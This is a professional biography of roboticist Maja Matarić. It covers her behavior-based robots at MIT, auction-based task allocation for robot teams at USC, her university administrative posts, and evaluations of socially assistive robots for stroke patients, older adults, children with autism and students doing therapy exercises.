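# Maja Matarić: a professional biography, from behavior-based robots at MIT to socially assistive robots at USC

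## Education and the robots she built at MIT, 1987–1994

Maja Matarić is an American computer scientist and Distinguished Professor at the University of Southern California (USC), with appointments in computer science, neuroscience and pediatrics. She helped define socially assistive robotics, the study of robots that help people through social interaction, such as coaching or encouragement, rather than physical work. She earlier studied how a robot can find its way around a building and how a group of robots can complete a task without a leader. She began both lines of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she was a graduate student from 1987 to 1994.

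Matarić comes from Belgrade, then in Yugoslavia. Her father, an electrical engineer, died of cancer, and she emigrated to the United States in her teens with her mother, Mirjana Matarić, a writer and educator. She received her bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Kansas in May 1987, with a minor in cognitive neuroscience, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Her honors thesis was a program that recommended computer science courses to students. It was a "knowledge-based system", which drew on a stored body of expert knowledge, a mainstream approach to artificial intelligence at the time.

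The group she joined that September opposed much of that mainstream. Rodney Brooks, at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was building robots that stored very little and did almost no reasoning. He supervised both her master's and doctoral theses, and in her doctoral acknowledgments she calls him a rebel and "never a conservative". She also spent the summer of 1988 at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, consulted for a LEGO research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 1989 to 1990, and worked with Luc Steels at the Free University of Brussels in the summer of 1990. In the summer of 1991 she was at GTE Labs with Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, the method of learning from reward that her doctoral robots would use.

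### Robots without a planner

Under the older method of control, a robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them in memory, searched the model for a plan, acted on the plan and began again. The plan depended on an accurate model, which took time to build. If somebody moved a chair while the computer was still working, the plan would be wrong. The lecture notes *Deliberative control* list poor performance in complex, real-time surroundings among the features of this design.

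Behavior-based robotics replaces the central planner with many simple processes that run in parallel, each linking sensing directly to action. Brooks said that engineers using the older approach build functional modules, such as a planner, and hope that good behavior results. In his approach, he said, they build the behaviors, and an observer may then see something like planning in the robot as a whole.

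His subsumption architecture of 1986 made this idea concrete. The designer starts with a bottom layer that does one thing, such as keeping the robot from hitting anything, and gets it working on a real machine. A second layer, perhaps for wandering, is then added while the first keeps running. Each layer is built from small finite-state machines, processes that stay in one of a few states until a particular signal makes them change. A higher layer can affect a lower one only by replacing a signal on its way into one of these processes or blocking a signal on its way out. Otherwise, the lower layer runs as before.

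Matarić's master's project tried to put a map into a behavior-based robot without adding a conventional planner. Such robots moved quickly and coped well with clutter, but critics objected that they could do little else. A robot that responds only to its current sensor readings cannot set out for a room it cannot see, because it has no internal representation of that room. Critics argued that maps and route planning needed the central model Brooks had discarded, and that the sensible course was to add a conventional planner on top of the reactive layers.

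### Toto and its map

The robot was called Toto. It carried a ring of sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes, and a compass. Matarić (1990), in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, divides its control system into three layers. (The degree dates from January 1990, the technical report from May; the MIT library's copy of the thesis has a slightly different title, *A model for distributed mobile robot environment learning and navigation*.)

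The lowest layer is a few reflex-like rules for moving forward, turning away from things that are too close, and turning back toward things that are slipping out of range. Although none of the rules refers to walls, running them together makes the robot trace the edges of a room.

The second layer detects landmarks from that motion. If Toto keeps moving on a steady compass heading and the sonars on its right keep returning short distances, it must be passing a wall on the right. Short distances on both sides mean a corridor, and a heading that keeps wavering means a cluttered area. Individual readings can be inaccurate because the layer relies on patterns that hold for a while, so each landmark describes the robot's own movement.

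In the third layer, each landmark becomes a behavior. *Environment learning using a distributed representation* (Matarić, 1990) describes the map as a graph in which every node is a set of finite-state machines, all running in parallel. Each node stores a landmark's type, compass direction, and rough size and position. The second layer reports each landmark it detects to every node at once, and each node compares the report with its own description. A node that matches becomes active and represents the robot's current position. If none matches, a blank node stores the new description and links to the node for the previous landmark. Because all the nodes compare at the same time, finding the robot's position takes no longer on a large map than on a small one.

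Toto uses the same network to plan routes. In an imaginary office with four landmarks, Toto is in one corridor, A, and its goal is a second corridor, D. It can get there along a wall, B, which is 4 meters long, or through a cluttered area, C, which is 9 meters long.

1. Node D starts sending out a signal, which reaches its neighbors B and C.
2. Each adds its own length to the signal and passes it on. Node A now receives a 4 from B and a 9 from C.
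3. A is the active node, so its choice counts. It takes the smaller number, and the robot turns toward B.
4. The lower layers carry Toto along the wall until the sonar and compass pattern matches B's description. B becomes active, receives the signal straight from D, and the robot heads for D.

Both routes have the same number of landmarks, but the one through B is shorter in meters. Toto's network could find the shortest path by either measure, in time that grew only in proportion to the size of the map. The robot never stores a list of steps. The signal keeps flowing through the network, so if somebody carries Toto to C, node C becomes active as soon as the robot recognizes the place, and the route from there is already available. If a closed door separates B from D, Toto detects that it has failed to arrive and removes that link from the map. The only signal still reaching B then comes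 the long way round, through C and A.

This design was her answer to the objection. Toto could plan with a map, but the map was built from the same kind of components as its wall-tracing reflexes, and no separate program used it. Biographical accounts of Matarić describe Toto as the first behavior-based system to learn maps as it went, but that claim does not appear in the abstract of her 1990 report.

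Matarić published the design in an IEEE journal in June 1992, as *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots*. She had run more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, where a marker fixed to Toto's base drew its path on the one-foot floor tiles. Sonar noise was the weak point. In about a third of the trials, according to the publisher's summary of the reprinted paper, Toto followed a boundary without recognizing it as a landmark. That is a high rate, although missing a landmark is probably a milder error than recording a false one, because it only leaves a gap in the map. The method also suited offices in particular, since it needed plenty of walls and corridors, and the compass gave a rough heading wherever the robot was.

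### Twenty robots and five behaviors

For her doctorate, Matarić moved from one robot to a fleet of 20, which the laboratory called the Nerd Herd and which she describes in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (Matarić, 1994). Other researchers had mostly used small numbers of robots. The physical systems she surveys there include several pairs that moved boxes or other objects together and one group of four that pushed pucks into a heap.

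Each robot was a four-wheeled vehicle 12 inches long, with bump sensors, infrared sensors and a small forklift for picking up metal pucks. Matarić acknowledged that the hardware was poor. Steering could be off by as much as 30 degrees, and infrared sensitivity varied from robot to robot and even between the two prongs of one fork. Because the infrared sensors could not tell a robot from a wall, each robot worked out its position from two radio beacons and broadcast it to those nearby. Up to half of that data arrived wrong or not at all. She considered the unreliability an advantage for the experiment, because any rule that worked on these robots could not depend on precision.

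Her central idea was the basis behavior (usually written "basic behavior" in the thesis). She proposed that each kind of task has a small set of group behaviors that can be combined to produce all the others the task requires, and that no behavior in the set can be made from the rest. She chose five for robots moving about on a floor. Each robot applies the same rules to what it can sense or receive by radio nearby.

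| Basis behavior | What the group does | Rule on each robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-wandering | Moves about without collisions | If the nearest robot is on the left, turn right; otherwise turn left. Turn away from other obstacles, and back up if stuck. With nothing near, go forward and now and then change heading. |
| Following | Forms a queue | If there is a robot ahead on the right only, turn right; on the left only, turn left. |
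| Dispersion | Spreads out to a minimum spacing | Move away from the average position of the robots nearby. |
| Aggregation | Gathers to within a maximum spacing | If the nearest robot is too far off, move toward the average position; otherwise stop. |
| Homing | Reaches a given place | Turn toward home and go; stop on arrival. |

Dispersion and aggregation use the same calculation with the sign changed. If a robot at position p has k neighbors within range, at positions p₁ to pₖ, their average position is C = (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k. The robot moves at a fixed speed in the direction C − p to aggregate, and in the opposite direction, −(C − p), to disperse. Because C is an average, one wrong position among several shifts it only a little.

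Matarić tested every behavior in at least 20 trials on the robots, and again in a simulator that could handle up to 50 robots. The clearest results were for following, in which two robots stayed in line for an average of 111.4 seconds before one lost the other, and three robots for 111.1 seconds. She interprets the similar times as a sign that following is purely local. Each robot responds only to the one in front, so the length of the queue makes no difference. That seems right for any single pair, but a longer queue should still break sooner because it has more links that can fail, and two group sizes are limited evidence.

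Homing worked, but less smoothly. In one run with five robots, four got home within 100 seconds and the fifth about 30 seconds later, all by winding paths. The robots got in each other's way more as they neared home.

Matarić compared the simple local rule with a central controller that knew every robot's position. The best way to spread out a group is generally very hard to compute, so she chose tightly packed, symmetrical starting positions for which she could work it out. The central controller was faster, as expected, but she reported that the local rule was slower only by a constant factor in simulated groups of 3 to 20 robots. She also tried a hierarchy in which the higher-ranked robot moved first while those around it waited. This was slightly better for gathering and slightly worse for spreading out, but neither difference was statistically significant.

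### Flocking and foraging

One of the two ways to combine basis behaviors is to add their outputs. Each behavior produces a direction and a speed, so the robot can take a weighted sum and follow the result. Flocking can be produced this way. Aggregation pulls the robots together, safe-wandering (or dispersion) keeps them from touching, and homing gives the flock a destination. On the physical robots, safe-wandering and aggregation were enough to hold a flock together once Matarić had set their two distances properly.

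No robot led the flock, and the ones at the front changed as their speeds varied. When she put a barrier about two robots wide in the way, the flock split around it and rejoined on the far side. Flocks of four or fewer were less stable, while larger ones kept going even when one robot's position sensor failed and that robot drifted off. Flocking also eased the traffic jam around home. A robot might take a longer path than it would have alone, but on average the robots arrived sooner.

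The other way is to switch between behaviors, running one at a time depending on conditions. Foraging, in which the group collects pucks and brings them home, uses switching. Five yes-or-no conditions determine what a robot does: whether it is at home, has a puck, is crowded, is behind a robot in the same state as itself (with or without a puck), and senses a puck. These conditions have 32 combinations, and the whole controller is a table with one row for each. A robot that starts in a crowd at home disperses, then wanders once it has room. If it comes across a puck, it picks it up and heads home, but if it is behind another robot carrying a puck, it follows that robot. At home it drops the puck and starts again.

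Most foraging runs stopped after 15 minutes, with about two thirds of the pucks collected. Searching caused much of the delay, because the robots did not remember where they had found pucks before. The robots also kept knocking pucks about, which had the odd side effect of spreading them over a wider area and making a wandering robot more likely to find one. Matarić cites this as something a standard mathematical model would have missed.

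One robot can forage alone, so the team's only advantage was speed. In her tests a group was always faster than a single robot, but larger groups lost more time to avoiding each other. Her fleet had up to 20 robots, but the foraging runs she plots used six or seven at a time, and the plots for the other behaviors mostly show fewer.

### Learning to forage

Matarić had written the foraging table by hand. In the second half of the thesis, she used a group of four newer robots with more reliable hardware to study whether robots could fill in such a table themselves.

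She deliberately kept the problem small by building in obstacle avoidance, grasping a puck and dropping it at home. She reasoned that learning to avoid collisions by having them could wreck the robot. The robot had to learn only when to use each of four behaviors: safe-wandering, dispersion, homing and a new one, resting, which was meant for "night" on an internal clock. Four yes-or-no facts defined the conditions: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was too close and whether it was night. The 16 possible conditions and 4 behaviors gave a table of 64 numbers, all starting at 50.

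In her method the number for a condition and a behavior rises or falls with the reward the robot receives while using that behavior in that condition:

A(c, b) = sum of all rewards R received so far for behavior b in condition c

Whenever something changed, such as night falling or another robot coming near, the robot received a reward or penalty and chose again. It first tried any behavior it had not yet used in that condition. Once it had tried them all, it chose the one with the highest number.

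The rewards made learning difficult because a robot might do everything right for minutes before it got a puck home, and other robots constantly interrupted it. Matarić compared three ways of giving feedback, running twenty 15-minute trials of each, and scored the robots by how much they had learned of a correct policy she had worked out by hand.

- Q-learning, then as now a standard algorithm, with a reward only for dropping a puck at home: at most a third of the policy.
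- Her summing rule with rewards for subgoals, such as grasping a puck or waking up at home, and penalties for dropping a puck or waking anywhere else: about 60 percent on average.
- The same rule and rewards plus two "progress estimators", which paid the robot for getting farther from an intruder, or nearer to home while it carried a puck, and penalized the opposite: at least two thirds.

The first result is weaker evidence about Q-learning than it may seem, because the algorithm and the amount of feedback changed together. Q-learning with the richer rewards might have done much better. The second and third methods differ only in the progress estimators, so comparing them gives clearer evidence. That comparison supports her main point that a robot in a noisy world needs feedback on its progress during a task.

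She describes learning with both estimators as consistent and complete in the opening chapter, but reports limits in the results chapter. Some situations, such as night falling while a robot carried a puck and avoided another robot, were too rare for the robots to try all the options. Searching for pucks was also slow to learn, because no estimator could measure a robot's progress toward a puck it had not found. The best results could still be very good. In an example table learned by one robot, the top choice agrees with her hand-made policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception is a robot with a puck and an intruder close by in the daytime, where wandering scored 100 and homing, the correct choice, scored 95.

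With all three methods, each robot took longer to learn when more robots were learning at once. Only dispersion was easier to learn in a crowd. Matarić thought the remedy was social rules such as giving way, but she saw that her method would struggle to teach them because yielding benefits the group and earns the yielding robot nothing. She had started on an algorithm in which robots also watched what their neighbors did and what reward they got for it. She received her doctorate in May 1994 and stayed at the laboratory as a postdoctoral fellow until December, then continued her work on robot teams at Brandeis University.

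## Brandeis, USC and the offices she held, 1995–2021

Matarić became an assistant professor at Brandeis University, outside Boston, in January 1995, with posts in the computer science department and the Volen National Center for Complex Systems. That April she founded the Interaction Lab, which she has led ever since. Her first grant, $375,000 from the Office of Naval Research, had started in March and was for work on automatically generating control programs for groups of robots, according to her October 2007 CV. The lab was more than two years old when she moved to USC, though some biographical accounts say it began there.

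At Brandeis she kept up her interest in animal and human groups. In fall 1996 she taught a seminar called Social Behavior, with readings on the evolution of cooperation, on monkeys and chimpanzees, and on misunderstandings in conversation. An undergraduate in her lab, Dani Goldberg, wrote an honors thesis on interference between robots, the problem that had slowed her larger foraging teams at MIT.

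She moved to USC in September 1997, again as an assistant professor. George Bekey, who had joined the faculty in 1962, recruited her, according to a National Academy of Engineering tribute to him. Robohub's *History and outlook with George Bekey and Rodney Brooks* (2012) recounts that Bekey helped create the "Phony Pony", a four-legged walking machine, in the 1960s and later founded USC's Robotics Research Laboratory.

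The 2007 CV lists Matarić as a co-investigator on Bekey's $998,000 contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for groups of robots that could learn. The contract began in May 1997, four months before she arrived at USC. The other co-investigator was Gaurav Sukhatme, who had been a doctoral student in Bekey's lab. Matarić became an associate professor in April 2001 and a full professor in April 2006.

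### Robots that bid for work

The twenty robots at MIT all followed the same rules and had no way to divide up a job. At USC, Matarić and her doctoral student Brian Gerkey began studying multi-robot task allocation, the problem of deciding which robot in a team should do which task.

Their reasons amount to a criticism of Matarić's earlier approach. In *Sold!*, Gerkey and Matarić (2002) grant that a group with no explicit coordination may be the simplest and most elegant solution to a particular problem. But they wanted teams of differently equipped robots that could handle many problems, and they expected people to find it easier to work with robots that cooperated on purpose. They used this deliberate cooperation only to assign tasks, so a team that received a foraging job could still carry it out as a swarm.

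Their system, MURDOCH, allocates tasks by auction. Its messages never address a robot by name. The sender lists the resources a task requires, such as a camera and the ability to move, and every available robot with those resources receives the message. This suits a team whose members break down or move out of radio range, because nobody has to keep a list of who is present. An auction has five steps:

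1. A program acting as auctioneer announces the task, along with a formula for scoring fitness. For a task at a certain spot, the formula might be the distance to it.
2. Each robot that receives the message works out its own score.
3. It broadcasts the score as a bid.
4. After 1.5 seconds the auctioneer picks the best bid and gives the winner a contract for a limited time.
5. The auctioneer checks progress and renews the contract until the work is finished. If the robot stops answering or gets nowhere, the contract lapses and the task goes up for auction again.

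Gerkey and Matarić ran MURDOCH for about three hours with seven robots and a desktop computer connected to an overhead camera. The tasks, which arrived at random, were following a colored object, standing guard, clearing small boxes to the edge of the room, and logging positions from above. A robot with a low battery stopped bidding and went to a charging station.

A second set of trials needed much closer cooperation. Two robots had to push a box about 3 meters to a goal they could not see because the box blocked their view. A third robot, the watcher, stood on the far side, measured the angle of the box with a laser and auctioned off a push on the left and a push on the right. Each push lasted three seconds, and the watcher auctioned the faster one first.

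After 1.2 meters the experimenters seized one pusher and switched it off. From then on, the remaining robot took only the first push in each pair. It pushed one end until the box had turned too far, then changed sides. In some other trials they cut the power to a robot's motors while it went on bidding, so the watcher had to detect that it was making no progress. In others they returned a "dead" robot to the team partway through. Gerkey and Matarić concluded that auctions were a viable and effective way to coordinate physical robots. They compared the box trials only with the same team working without a fault, which is a good test of tolerance to failure but cannot show that an auction beats other ways of dividing work. They believed MURDOCH was the first auction system proven on physical robots across more than one kind of task.

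MURDOCH controlled its robots through Player, a program that handles a robot's sensors and motors so that researchers can write control software without dealing with each device directly. USC's Robotics Research Laboratory developed Player with HRL Laboratories and released it free as part of the Player/Stage project. Gerkey completed his doctorate in May 2003 and later became chief executive of Open Robotics, which is best known for the Robot Operating System, also free.

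### The cost of a greedy choice

MURDOCH gives each task to the best robot free at that moment and never reconsiders, an approach computer scientists call greedy. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) worked out how much a team can lose by using a greedy approach.

They first needed a common scale for comparing robots. If a robot can do a task with expected quality Q at expected cost C, its utility for that task is U = Q − C. Its utility is zero if it cannot do the task or if C is at least as great as Q. A robot with quality 20 and cost 10 is therefore as good a choice as one with quality 15 and cost 5. The aim is to maximize the team's total utility.

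Take two robots and two tasks, with one task for each robot:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 1 |

A greedy method picks the largest number, 10, and gives task 1 to A. That leaves task 2 for B, which adds 1, for a total of 11. Giving task 2 to A and task 1 to B yields 9 + 9 = 18. In MURDOCH the outcome would depend on which task came up first. If task 2 did, A would win it and B would take task 1, so the team would reach 18 by luck.

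When all the tasks are known at the start, greedy choice always achieves at least half of the best total. Gerkey and Matarić take this bound from earlier mathematics. Each greedy pick rules out at most two pairings from the best assignment, one that uses the same robot and one that uses the same task. Both were still available when the greedy method chose, so neither can be worth more than its pick. In this example, the pick worth 10 rules out two pairings worth 9 each. If those pairings were worth 9.99 each and the one worth 1 were worth 0, greedy choice would get 10 out of a possible 19.98, which is close to the worst case of half.

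The guarantee is weaker when tasks arrive one at a time and robots cannot switch, as in MURDOCH. Gerkey and Matarić put it at one third of the best total, citing a 1993 result by Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs. That result covers scores that behave like distances between points, a condition Gerkey and Matarić leave out. Without that condition, there is no limit to how far the team's total can fall below the best one. Suppose robot A scores 2 on the first task and robot B scores 1, so A gets the task. Then a second task arrives on which A would have scored 1,000 and B scores nothing. The team ends up with 2 when it could have had 1,001.

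One third is also the most that any method can guarantee under those conditions. Gerkey and Matarić concluded that nobody could build an allocator with a better worst-case guarantee than MURDOCH's without a forecast of coming tasks or the freedom to reassign robots. Another method might still do better on ordinary work.

When all the tasks are known, a different kind of auction can find the best assignment by adjusting the price of each task until no two robots choose the same task. Suppose the price is 2 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. Robot A would net 8 from task 1 and 9 from task 2, so it chooses task 2. Robot B would net 7 from task 1 and 1 from task 2, so it chooses task 1. This is the assignment worth 18. MURDOCH's auctions have a single round and no prices, so they cannot correct a bad match this way.

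A central computer can also calculate the answer with the Hungarian method, a standard procedure from 1955. When Gerkey and Matarić timed it on a 700-megahertz Pentium III, it took less than a millisecond for tens of robots and less than a second for 300. Robot soccer teams, which had at most 11 players and often assigned roles greedily, could therefore have used the exact method with very little computing time. It is less clear whether they would have played any better. Gerkey and Matarić acknowledged anecdotal evidence that greedy choice works extremely well on typical robot problems, and left the question for later research.

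### Eight kinds of problem

The two-robot example belongs to the easiest of eight classes in their taxonomy. They sorted problems by whether each robot can do one task at a time or several at once, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the team assigns only the current tasks or also plans ahead.

| Robots and tasks | Assigning current tasks only | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One task per robot, one robot per task | Optimal assignment: exact and fast | Scheduling: hard |
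| One task per robot, several robots per task | Splitting the team into separate groups: hard | Forming groups and scheduling them: hard |
| Several tasks per robot, one robot per task | The same problem as in the row above, with robots and tasks swapped | Likewise |
| Several tasks per robot, several robots per task | Choosing groups that may overlap: hard | Scheduling overlapping groups: hard, with no approximate method known to the authors |

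"Hard" means NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The table is useful in practice because each class matches a problem already familiar from another field. For example, dividing a team into separate groups has the same mathematical form as assigning crews to airline flights, and researchers had spent decades developing good approximate methods for that problem.

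Gerkey and Matarić then compared six existing systems, all of which addressed the easiest class. One was Broadcast of Local Eligibility, which Matarić and her colleague Werger had published in 2001. Its robots announce their scores for every task once a second, and the best pairings stay in place until the next round. The six research groups had described their systems in different terms and tested them on different jobs, but nearly all the systems used greedy choice or a close variant, and their computing and communication requirements were almost the same. This is arguably the paper's most useful finding, since it suggests that several groups had been reinventing one method.

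The taxonomy assumes that tasks are independent, but real tasks often are not. When several robots carry goods along the same road, they slow each other down, so the road's value to one robot depends on what the others are doing. Gerkey and Matarić exclude such cases, although Matarić had studied this example with Torbjørn Dahl and Sukhatme in 2002, using robots that learned from experience which roads to take. A later paper, *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, describes their taxonomy as widely used and aims to cover the interrelated tasks it omits.

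### A center and two laboratories

In August 2002 Matarić became founding director of USC's Center for Robotics and Embedded Systems, now the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Center (RASC). The name changed between October 2007, when her CV still used the old one, and February 2015, when *Maja Matarić on Robots, Friends and Movies* (McKissick, 2015) used the new one. Robohub's *Women in Robotics Update* still used the old name in December 2020.

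The center brings together robotics work from across the university. Its website covers flying, swimming, legged and tabletop robots, among others, and has pages for faculty, teaching, public outreach and young researchers looking for academic jobs. Korkmaz (2024) posted the news of Bekey's death there in *In Memoriam*. The Interaction Lab is Matarić's group within the center and follows her research interests, which had turned toward assistive robots by the mid-2000s.

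The Robotics Research Laboratory is the older lab that Bekey founded. Matarić has helped run it since January 1998, as director according to her 2007 CV and as co-director according to her 2025 CV. The two labs and the center overlap in practice. Gerkey and Matarić gave the Robotics Research Laboratory as their address in the 2002 auction paper, and in 2004 they credited the Interaction Lab as "part of" the center.

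### University offices

Matarić took on two roles at the university or school level within months of becoming a full professor. She spent a year as president-elect of the Academic Senate, which represents USC's faculty, and that year she also co-chaired a task force on how the university administered research. She was president of the Senate from mid-2006 to June 2007. As president she joined the committee drawing up USC's strategic plan, and she served on it until 2009.

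In July 2006 she also became senior associate dean for research in the Viterbi School of Engineering. She was then the school's vice dean for research from July 2011 to December 2019. Much of the work continued across both jobs. She started workshops for new faculty, panels for doctoral students and postdocs who wanted academic careers, and a yearly program in which colleagues reviewed grant proposals before submission. From 2010 an internal incubator supported more than a dozen new research centers. She also organized meetings between engineers and USC's schools of medicine, communication, social work and gerontology, whose fields were close to her own work on robots for health and aging.

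Some accounts combine the two posts. A USC biography lists her as vice dean from 2006 to 2019. The confusion may come from the 2025 CV, in which Matarić dates the two jobs separately in the list of appointments but puts the achievements of both under one heading, "Vice Dean for Research (Jul 2006-Dec 2019)".

She became USC's interim vice president of research in January 2020, about two months before the pandemic closed most American campuses. The office had 166 staff in nine units, whose work included research contracts, ethical review of studies on people, animal facilities and the commercial use of inventions. From May 2020 she chaired working groups on restarting research and on contact tracing. She awarded $1.7 million in internal grants for COVID-19 research that year and set up websites where researchers could find current rules and potential collaborators.

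She also created councils on research strategy, innovation and research data, and oversaw the reaccreditation of USC's human-subjects and animal research programs. By her account, USC reached a record of nearly $1 billion in externally funded research during her term, and grant proposals rose, especially from women and other groups whose submissions fell elsewhere. Work in earlier years probably contributed a good deal to the funding record, since large grants take a long time to win and are paid out over several years.

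Her term ended in July 2021. She then served as special advisor to USC's provost, the university's chief academic officer, from August to December 2021.

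## Socially assistive robots and what the studies found

Matarić has said she turned to assistive robots because she wanted to be able to tell her daughter that her robots helped people. Her lab's early projects were with hospital patients. One robot encouraged people recovering from a stroke to exercise a weakened arm, and another coached heart patients through breathing exercises after surgery, both without touching the patient.

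In 2005 she and David Feil-Seifer, a doctoral student in the lab, named and defined this kind of work. *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* places it where two existing fields overlap. Assistive robotics had mostly meant machines that help through physical contact, such as robotic wheelchairs and devices that move a patient's arm. Socially interactive robotics, a term from a 2003 survey by Terrence Fong and colleagues, covered robots whose main task is interaction for its own sake. A socially assistive robot also works by interacting with people, but its purpose is to help them make measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning.

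Stroke was their main example. In constraint-induced therapy, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the affected limb, without having to touch it. A robot could do some of that coaching. The United States had more than 730,000 strokes a year, and they calculated that six weeks of therapy for each patient would require over thirty million days of care. A robot that doesn't touch the patient is also safer, and therefore easier to test.

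Feil-Seifer and Matarić acknowledged that patients might like a robot that did nothing measurable for them, and that a computer might suffice if the robot never touched anyone. They expected a physical body to make people more engaged, but wrote that nobody had yet shown how greater engagement would improve therapy or learning.

They named a field in which others were already working. Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues had written about robotic playmates for children with autism in 2002, and the Pearl project had built a robot that helped older people keep to a schedule. In 2007, Matarić, Adriana Tapus and Brian Scassellati of Yale set out the field's "grand challenges". Scassellati later led a $10 million National Science Foundation project that began in 2012 and included USC.

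### Bandit and the exercise coach

Bandit, the lab's best-known robot of those years, had a humanoid torso with movable arms and a simple face, mounted on a wheeled base. Feil-Seifer used it with children with autism. Some played with it, while others kept away or hid against the wall.

In a 2011 conference paper, he and Matarić described a program that used an overhead camera to tell these reactions apart. It classified a child's behavior as interacting with the robot, interacting with a parent, avoiding the robot, or hiding by the wall, and its classifications matched those of human observers 91.4 percent of the time. Such a program would be useful because a robot that cannot detect when it is upsetting a child should not be left to run a session. The result shows how well the program recognized behavior in a small group of children, not whether Bandit improved their social skills.

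Juan Fasola, another doctoral student, made Bandit into an exercise coach for older adults. The robot demonstrated arm exercises for a seated person to copy, watched the person's movements and gave feedback. In *Using Socially Assistive Human–Robot Interaction to Motivate Physical Exercise for Older Adults* (2012), Fasola and Matarić based the design on psychological research on intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something because it is satisfying in itself. In *Socially Assistive Robot Exercise Coach* (2013), they stressed that the robot both ran the session and took part in it.

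They tested the coach's manner and its physical presence. Older adults preferred a version that praised them and made conversation to one that only gave instructions and feedback. In a study that bears directly on the question from 2005, Fasola and Matarić compared the physical robot with a simulated version of the same coach on a screen, using 33 older adults over several sessions. The participants found the physical robot more enjoyable, more helpful and more socially attractive. Most earlier comparisons of this kind had relied on young adults, so this study added evidence about older people. The preference is clear enough, but a few sessions cannot show whether people with a robot would still be exercising months later, or would be fitter than people with a screen.

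Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) reviewed such comparisons in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* and asked when a robot is worth using in place of "simpler and cheaper virtual agents". They concluded that physical robots did better across a broad range of settings, especially in tasks that depend on a relationship with the user.

### Kiwi in the home

Kiwi, a small tabletop robot, spent about a month in the home of each of 17 children with autism, aged three to seven. The children played mathematics games on a tablet while the robot gave instructions and encouragement. A learning program adjusted the difficulty and the amount of help for each child. Caitlyn Clabaugh, Matarić and colleagues reported in 2019 that every child improved at the skills in the games and was engaged most of the time.

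A month at home without a researcher in the room is a much harder test for a robot than an hour in a laboratory. But every family in the study had a robot, and young children who practice arithmetic for a month will probably improve anyway, so the study cannot separate Kiwi's effect from the effect of the games.

Scassellati's group reported a similar month-long study of 12 children in *Science Robotics* in 2018. They found that the children had become better at sharing attention with an adult when the robot was absent. This is closer to what a family would want from the therapy, although this study also had no comparison group that went without the robot.

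Shomik Jain, Matarić and colleagues used the recordings from the Kiwi homes for a second paper, published in *Science Robotics* in 2020. They wanted a robot to recognize when a child had lost interest. Using data from seven of the children, they labeled stretches of video as engaged or disengaged, then trained models to predict the label from the child's face, gaze and performance in the game, and from the sound in the room. They trained some models on data from other children, and some on early sessions with the same child the model would later be applied to.

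The models scored about 90 percent on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen engaged moment above a randomly chosen disengaged one. This is different from being right 90 percent of the time. The researchers also ran the models on recordings after the sessions. They could show that the predictions would have prompted the robot to step in at sensible moments, but not that stepping in would have brought a child back to the game.

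### Blossom and the therapy exercises

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behavior. Therapists often assign exercises to do between sessions, but many patients skip them. The lab compared three ways of delivering such exercises to university students in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024). The final version was published in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* in 2026.

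Fourteen students used Blossom, an open-source tabletop robot with a crocheted cover. It cost about $450 to build, including its small computer. The robot read out replies from OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 and moved its head slowly up and down as if breathing. Twelve students used a text chatbot running on the same model, and another 12 filled in standard cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) worksheets on a web page. Students in all three groups typed their answers. The exercises were required for eight days and optional for the next seven. The researchers excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression, and had the language model check each reply for problematic advice before the student received it.

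| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General distress, day 1 to day 15 (lower is better) | 67.4 to 58.6 | No significant change | 64.1 to 46.3 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average number of optional days used, out of 7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

The robot did better than the chatbot, but distress fell about twice as far in the worksheet group, which used neither a robot nor a language model. Kian and colleagues call this a paradox because the worksheets never produced a significant drop in anxiety within a single session. They suggest that worksheets may demand more mental effort and so teach the skills better, even if they bring less immediate relief.

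Even the robot's lead over the chatbot is uncertain. Kian and colleagues compared each group's distress with its own starting level but did not test whether one group improved more than another. The chatbot students also began with less distress, at about 53.5, which left them less room to improve. Kian and colleagues think this difference is unlikely to explain the result because it was not statistically significant. But with 12 to 14 people in a group, a 14-point difference can easily fall short of statistical significance and still affect the result.

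The anxiety scores have a similar problem. Before the first day's session, the robot group averaged 66.4 and the chatbot group 46.8, and this time the difference was significant. Several students said they had felt nervous about using a robot. The researchers themselves note that some of the relief students reported afterwards may have been relief from a worry the robot had caused.

A further analysis used all 297 sessions and adjusted for how anxious each student had been beforehand. After a session, robot users scored 6.3 points lower than worksheet users, and chatbot users scored 6.7 points lower. On this measure, the robot's physical body gave no advantage over the chatbot. Both seemed to help the more anxious students most.

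During the optional week, chatbot users came back most often on average, but the differences between the groups were not significant, so the results on motivation were unclear. Students with a robot said that seeing it on the desk reminded them to do the exercises. They also complained that the advice was generic, and some believed the robot remembered earlier conversations because the language model's replies implied that it did.

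The best evidence for the robot comes from what students typed. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, had four trained undergraduates code the transcripts of the 26 robot and chatbot users. They rated how much each reply disclosed opinions, judgments and emotions, and whether the student was participating actively. Between the first and last day, the share of highly personal replies rose from 27 to 42 percent with the robot and fell from 20 to 12 percent with the chatbot. The share of active replies rose from 84 to 90 percent with the robot and fell from 79 to 69 percent with the chatbot.

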